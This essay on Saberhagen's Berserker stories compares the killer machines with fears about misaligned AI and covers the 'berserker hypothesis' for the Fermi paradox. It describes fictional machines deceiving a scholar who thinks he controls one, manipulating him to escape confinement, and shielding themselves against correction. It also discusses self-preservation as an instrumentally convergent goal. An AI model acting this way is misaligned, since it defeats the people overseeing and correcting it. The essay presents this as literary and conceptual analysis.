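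The randomness affects only the choice of tactics, never the goal, so it isn't a kind of disobedience. In a contest where each side tries to guess the other's next move, any fixed habit can be exploited, including always choosing the most promising move. Saberhagen gives this reason in *Wings Out of Shadow* (1974), where berserkers use randomising devices to beat opponents who play by the odds. The randomness occasionally produces a bad choice, and one such choice may have saved Del's life. But if no enemy can predict a berserker, its makers can't either, so they would have had trouble supervising it even if they had wanted to.

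### How the Builders died

Later books call the berserkers' makers the Builders and their enemy the Red Race. In the usual version of the backstory, the berserkers wiped out both. The blog review *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* says the weapons followed their programming "to the letter". The cover of *The Berserker Wars* (1981) advertises a "Frankenstein weapon" that destroyed its creator along with the enemy.

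That version makes the careless order much more likely. An order to destroy all life covered the Builders too, and they can't have meant it to unless they were suicidal. Perhaps they thought a blanket order was safer, because a machine that has to tell friends from enemies can be fooled. This is speculation, but it would explain why clever engineers gave such a stupid command.

Kirkus Reviews gives a different account in its notice of *Berserker's Star* (2003), where the Builders programmed the machines to kill the enemy aliens, and the machines, now independent, kill life wherever they find it. If that is right, the berserkers have gone beyond their orders, through disobedience or a fault. In the publisher's description of *The Early Tales*, on Saberhagen's official site, the two races fought "a war of mutual extinction" that the weapon ended, which leaves open who killed whom. Some of the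 Builders may have survived, since Kirkus Reviews reports that humans in *Berserker Kill* (1993) form an alliance with members of this supposedly vanished race.

Reviewers and blurb writers condense the story, so their wording can't settle what Saberhagen had in mind. Most versions fit the explanation that the Builders gave a careless order, but that doesn't make them innocent. They set out to exterminate the Red Race, and the weapon did so as intended, becoming misaligned only when it went on to kill everyone else.

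### Was there an off switch?

One reader in *Berserker Q6*, an online book-club discussion, remembers Saberhagen mentioning several times that the berserkers once had safety codes, now lost. The reader quotes no passage, and the 1963 story has no such codes. The reader also suspects that Saberhagen never quite settled the backstory, and the conflicting summaries support this.

Saberhagen describes a possible safeguard in *Some Events at the Templar Radiant* (1979). Georgicus Sabel, a scholar in a space fortress, secretly revives the brain of a wrecked berserker because its memory may contain observations he needs for his research. He reasons that the living Builders must sometimes have wanted to approach their machines, if only to test them in the laboratory, so there must be a way to disable the urge to kill while leaving the memory intact.

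Sabel's computer measures the berserker's brain in operation and finds a way to disable its "prime programmed command." A small cylinder of a caesium-137 compound, connected across two points in the arming mechanism, should disable the command for thirty years, one half-life of the isotope. Sabel reassembles the berserker with the cylinder in place where he found it, half buried in melted rock, and it tells him, "Now I am constrained."

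The berserker first answers his questions with a recording full of garbage. Sabel realises that he told it what format his recorder needed but never ordered it to use that format. On his next visit the berserker shows him a legendary queen, Helen Dardan, and tells him where she may still lie in suspended animation. He finds a capsule there and revives the woman inside, an impostor working for the machine's human followers. She keeps him occupied while the others dig the berserker out. In the last scene Sabel lies paralysed by a police stun weapon. He can see the cylinder, trailing a cut wire, in a conspirator's pocket and hear the berserker coming through the rock.

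Saberhagen never shows whether the cylinder worked. The followers explain that Sabel's power supply let the berserker call them for help some days earlier, so they may have removed the cylinder before the berserker lied to him about the queen. But the berserker probably made that call with the cylinder still in place, so either the cylinder never worked, or it suppressed the order to kill and left the berserker free to arrange a rescue.

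Even a working cylinder would have been no use for stopping a fleet, because somebody has to open each berserker, fit the device by hand and come back within thirty years. The cylinder is more like the lock a mechanic puts on a switch before reaching into a machine. The Builders put more effort into keeping strangers out. They coded the memory so thoroughly that the largest computer in human space couldn't decode it before the universe ended, and Sabel fears they also fitted devices to destroy any captured machine that someone tried to analyse. These defences work equally well against someone who only wants to correct the machine.

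### What they share with a rogue AI

In his 1977 memoir, Saberhagen summed up his idea as "automated war machines that no one can turn off", which is a fair description of what many people fear from artificial intelligence. In the stories, the berserkers also outlast the war they were made for and learn their enemies' language from prisoners. Saberhagen suggests in the first story that centuries of fighting may have taught them caution.

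The berserkers also bargain, though rarely in good faith. One offers Del a game of checkers in order to test a weapon on him. The berserker in Sabel's laboratory is franker at first. It offers information in return for lives to destroy, and when Sabel fetches a laboratory animal, it insists on a human being. It becomes deceptive only after he thinks he has it under control.

Berserkers can repair and improve themselves in secret automated bases, where they also build more berserkers. Saberhagen had a practical reason for this, since it let him continue the series. In 1965 his editor, Pohl, worried that the story "Stone Place" had wiped out the machines and ended the series. Saberhagen wrote that he was "already too smart for that", and the berserkers came back.

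The berserkers' most disturbing resource is the humans who serve them, whom they call "goodlife". Everyone else is "badlife". In *Wings Out of Shadow* a collaborator named Greenleaf explains his bargain to Ian Malori, a historian the berserkers have captured aboard a warship. Greenleaf decided long ago that he wanted his death quick and easy, and not too soon. He considers the berserkers better masters than governments, parties or corporations, which use people up and let them drag on afterwards. "All they want is for us to die, not suffer," he says. But his own machine has just warned him that failure "will bring unpleasant stimuli", so it is willing to cause suffering when that is useful.

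By the time of Sabel's story the goodlife have an underground organisation, and human law punishes willing service to the berserkers with death. Sabel never joins. He surrounds the captive brain with force fields, keeps weapons away from it, limits its power and forbids his computer even to store the word "berserker". These precautions fail because the machine and its followers manipulate Sabel himself, who is hiding his research from the authorities, is vain about his scholarship and badly wants the beautiful queen to be real. The followers' leader tells him, "Even you have already served." A central worry about advanced AI is that a clever machine will escape confinement by manipulating its keeper, and this seems the closest parallel in the series.

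### Killing as the assignment

The comparison is imperfect because a berserker kills under orders to kill. Most worries about misaligned AI are about how a machine could do terrible damage while pursuing a goal that looks harmless, or even good.

An article on misaligned machines in fiction from AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to the subject, helps clarify this distinction. It begins with fables such as King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for but hasn't foreseen the consequences. It then discusses machines that try to take over the world, usually as a means to some other end. This is called an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that helps with almost any aim. Staying switched on is the standard example, since a machine that has been shut down can't do anything it was meant to do.

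Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, fits this pattern. It tries to exterminate people because they threaten its goals, and it fights back when they try to disable it. A berserker instead has killing as its goal, and survival, repair, learning and bargaining are means to that goal. When Sabel first reconnects his berserker in the rock, it immediately tries to restore its own power supply. The berserkers therefore illustrate very well how a machine with a fixed goal comes to seek power, knowledge, copies of itself and human helpers. They are much less useful for understanding how a goal becomes deadly, because theirs was deadly from the start.

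The obvious way to prevent berserkers is never to order a machine to kill everything. Midas's mistake is harder to prevent, because his wish seemed good when he made it. The best argument for calling berserkers misaligned is that the Builders may have thought their order was good too. They wanted to win a war, and they chose a simple, robust order that was so broad it killed them too. But the danger of "destroy anything that lived" is obvious from the wording, which isn't true of most goals people would really give an AI.

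In one respect the berserkers illustrate misaligned machines better than Skynet does. According to AISafety.info, many people in the field dislike the *Terminator* comparison because the public thinks of Skynet as malicious, whereas the real concern is a machine that doesn't care. Saberhagen describes the first berserker's war as "dedicated, unconscious", and Greenleaf, who knows the berserkers well, sees no cruelty in them, although SF Encyclopedia calls them "implacably life-hating".

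AISafety.info also warns against generalising from fiction and recommends treating such comparisons as illustrations rather than arguments. The berserkers bargain because Saberhagen needed a board game, and they multiply at least partly because he had a series to continue, so neither behaviour is evidence of what a real machine would do.

Few AI researchers or safety writers cite the berserkers by name. AISafety.info discusses golems, genies, Asimov's robots, *2001* and *Ex Machina* without mentioning them. This must be partly because far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Saberhagen. But the berserkers were also built to commit genocide, so they are of little use to a writer who wants to explain how good intentions go wrong.

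### Before and after Saberhagen

Sturgeon's 1948 story "There Is No Defense" anticipated most of Saberhagen's basic premise. According to SF Encyclopedia, its "Invader" is a spaceship left over from an ancient interstellar war and programmed to wipe out organic life. Saberhagen mostly added the name, the randomness and forty years of stories.

Saberhagen's influence is hard to prove. People have often assumed that the *Star Trek* episode "The Doomsday Machine" (1967), which features a planet-eating weapon from a forgotten war, borrowed from *Berserker*. *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* reports that the screenwriter, Norman Spinrad, disputes this, but does not say where he did so. Sturgeon's story was already nearly twenty years old, so Spinrad could have arrived at the idea without Saberhagen.

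The evidence is better for the video game series *Mass Effect*, in which ancient machines called Reapers periodically exterminate the galaxy's intelligent species. A commenter on the same review points out that one of the game's admirals serves on a ship called the *Qwib-Qwib*. The name is so unusual that it must come from the "qwibbian-qwibbian-kel" in Roger Zelazny's story for *Berserker Base*, a 1985 volume of the series with contributions from other writers. In that story, the qwibbian-qwibbian-kel is a weapon that the Red Race built too late to save itself from the berserkers.

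SF Encyclopedia also lists novels by Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and Alastair Reynolds among the berserkers' descendants. Some later writers gave their machines a reason to kill. Reynolds's Inhibitors, which first appear in *Revelation Space* (2000), kill as part of a very long-term plan that may even turn out to be benevolent. Because they kill as a means to another end, they are closer to the misaligned AI of current debate than Saberhagen's machines are.

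### Berserkers and the silent galaxy

Astronomers have made more use of the berserkers than AI researchers have. The "berserker hypothesis" is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old galaxy. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could send out probes that copy themselves at each star they reach, and that these probes would spread through the galaxy in much less time than it has existed. Since none are here, he concluded that no other civilisation has ever existed to launch them.

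The berserker hypothesis holds instead that the probes exist and are the reason for the silence. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of proposed solutions, lists it as the "Deadly Probes hypothesis" and names Saberhagen among the novelists who have explored it. The probes in this account may be weapons built "intentionally or accidentally", so even proof that they existed wouldn't show whether their makers were careless or murderous.

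In his 1983 paper "The Great Silence", the astronomer and novelist David Brin explained the appeal of killer probes as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Most answers need every civilisation to behave alike, for example by staying at home or keeping quiet, but this one needs only a single civilisation to launch such probes once. The probes copy themselves, wait at each star and destroy any species soon after it discovers radio, before it can send many signals for others to hear.

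The obvious objection is that humans have used radio for more than a century. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that even berserkers that copy themselves slowly would very probably have reached and destroyed us by now. Defenders can suppose that the probes are thinly spread or slow to react, but each added assumption takes away some of the simplicity Brin admired.

Perhaps something has eaten the probes. Copying errors might produce mutants that no longer recognise the originals as their own kind and consume them for parts. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, tested whether this could explain why we see no probes at all. They adapted the equations that ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. With *x* for the original probes and *y* for the predators, their version is:

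d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

Here α is the rate at which the originals multiply, β the rate at which predators destroy them, and *B* the small rate at which they mutate into predators. The predators gain δ from each encounter and break down at the rate γ. The term *Ay* is important because predator probes can mine asteroids and multiply with nothing to hunt, whereas foxes starve without rabbits. As long as *A* is larger than γ, the number of predators keeps growing. Once *y* passes (α − *B*)/β, the originals die faster than they multiply, and they go extinct. The galaxy ends up just as full of probes, but they are all predators.

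This result doesn't refute the berserker hypothesis, because the predators in the model eat other probes and there are no civilisations for them to kill. If its assumptions hold, it does rule out the hope that a swarm of replicating machines will thin itself out. Chen and colleagues also warn designers against making a badly mutated probe stop feeding, because linking the two functions lets a single mutation disturb both. That could produce predators that feed only on the original probes, and the swarm would stop growing exponentially. Its owners would consider this a failure, though anyone more afraid of the swarm than they are might prefer it.

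In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) extends Tipler's argument from our galaxy to the whole universe. (Michael Hart made a similar argument in 1975.) Kipping models an "infection", meaning anything that spreads from where it began and leaves no room for observers like us. Killer probes would count, as would peaceful ones that used up every planet. If *X* is the average number of infections that should have reached a given galaxy by now, the infected fraction of the universe is 1 − e^(−*X*).

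Infections can be very rare and still fill much of the universe. Suppose they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first arise 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Then half the universe is infected today if only one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10^17, has ever produced one. Raising the infected share from half to 99.9 per cent takes only ten times as many infections, because *X* has to rise from about 0.7 to 6.9. Speed matters even more, because the volume an infection can reach grows with the cube of its speed. Near the speed of light, infections from one galaxy in a billion are enough to fill half the universe.

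Our existence doesn't show that nobody has ever launched such a thing. Kipping points out that observers can exist only in places that infections haven't reached, so we would find ourselves in one of those however rare they were. He also considers a disputed principle that we should expect to live in the kind of universe that contains the most observers. If civilisations and infections become more common together, a universe with few infections has few civilisations, and one with many infections has little room left for them. The number of observers is greatest when about 63 per cent of the universe is infected. Kipping takes this as tacit support for the existence of infections, but concedes that other things could also suppress observers and that there is no settled theory of such reasoning. The argument is weak evidence for anything as specific as a berserker.

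Saberhagen's galaxy would puzzle these theorists because it isn't silent. In his memoir he describes it as having scores of planets colonised from Earth, with "an occasional alien race if I need one", and the berserkers still haven't destroyed all life after ages of trying.
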